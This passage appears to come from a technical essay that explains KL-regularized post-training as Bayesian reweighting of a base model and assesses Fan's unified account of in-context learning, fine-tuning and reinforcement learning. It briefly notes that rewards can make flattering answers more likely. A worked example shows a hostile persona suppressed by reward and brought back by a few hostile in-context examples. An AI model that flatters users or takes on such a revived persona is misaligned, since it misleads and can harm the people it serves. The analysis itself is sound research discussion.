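J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

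where β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan finds the maximum with calculus, but the properties of KL divergence give a shorter proof. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

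This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. For example, suppose the earlier model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e², and its probability rises to 0.65. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, as it would under Bayes' rule. But the reward isn't evidence about the world, and if flattering answers get higher rewards, the same formula makes them more probable.

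How this changes the prior over latent tasks depends on what the reward responds to. If the model's answers come from a mixture of tasks θ, the reweighted distribution is again a mixture, with

p*(θ) ∝ p(θ) E[exp(r/β) | θ]

p*(y | θ) ∝ p(y | θ) exp(r(y)/β)

The first line changes the prior over tasks, and the second changes the answers within each task. If all answers within a task get the same reward, only the prior changes. Suppose a model adopts a hostile persona 5% of the time, and every hostile answer gets a reward 1 lower than other answers. With β = 0.25, the probability of the persona falls to about 0.1%. If each hostile example in a prompt doubles the odds of the persona, about six more examples would cancel the change, provided the same reweighting applies to such prompts. Arora and colleagues' results for harmful behavior in Llama 3.1 fit this pattern.

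The other kind of change is the overconfidence that comes from rewarding correct guesses about coin flips. If each correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the expected reward is 0.75 for "heads" and 0.25 for "tails". With β = 0.25, the model's odds of guessing "heads" rise from 3:1 to 3e²:1, a probability of 0.957. To recover the model's estimate of the coin, a researcher would need to know the reward and β and divide out their effect.

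### How far the unified account goes

Fan uses the reweighting formula to connect in-context learning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Fan's account, each method defines a target distribution, either a Bayesian posterior or a model reweighted by reward, and then trains a network to approximate it. Fan limits the equivalence to the objectives and the form of the updates, and does not claim that practical algorithms reach the optimum.

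The experiments partly support this. Fan compared two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When the sampled answers stayed close to the original model, the two algorithms changed the weights in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 in all three runs. Without that restriction, the similarity fell to between 0.107 and 0.358. Reward-weighted fine-tuning, which has the same theoretical target, moved the weights in a clearly different direction even with the restriction (similarity 0.106 to 0.203).

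In another test, a model trained with a reward-weighted version of in-context learning solved 106 of 256 mathematics problems, compared with 100 for ordinary fine-tuning and 97 for GRPO. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The comparisons show that the methods can produce similar results, but not whether any trained model matches the reweighted distribution.

The account also offers an explanation for why DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, reportedly often did no better or even worse when its prompt included solved examples. Fan suggests that reinforcement learning had trained the model on prompts without examples, so examples were unfamiliar input. That is plausible, but the reweighting formula alone doesn't imply it. The formula applies separately to each prompt, so it doesn't explain why training on one kind of prompt should worsen the answers to another.

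### Direction and size

Feder and Urbanke predicted a loss of 2.237 bits for their networks with a written prior, and the actual loss was 2.309. Predictions from training text are much less precise. McCoy and colleagues predicted which of two conditions would be easier, but not by how much. In their cipher example, a shift that is 100 times as common as another has a prior advantage of about 6.6 bits, but converting that advantage into an accuracy would require knowing how reliably the model decodes.

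The numbers in the word-fluency results come from fitting a formula to the same answers it was meant to explain. Even so, word frequency and two other properties accounted for only 36.5% of the variation in how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced each word. For o3-mini, frequency and word length accounted for 18.8%. Chen and colleagues measured a large causal effect, but their hypothesis did not include a predicted size.

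Small models would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could train them on mostly natural text while controlling how often each cipher appears, so the frequencies would be known, as they are for a PFN. They could then measure decoding errors on one set of messages and use Bayes' rule to predict accuracy on another.

The reweighting formula gives a numerical prediction for larger models. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's and β is 0.25, training to the optimum should multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e⁴, or about 55, whatever the odds were before. A developer who knows the reward and has the model from before and after post-training could check this for thousands of answers. The test would show how closely post-training follows the formula, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the prior from pretraining.
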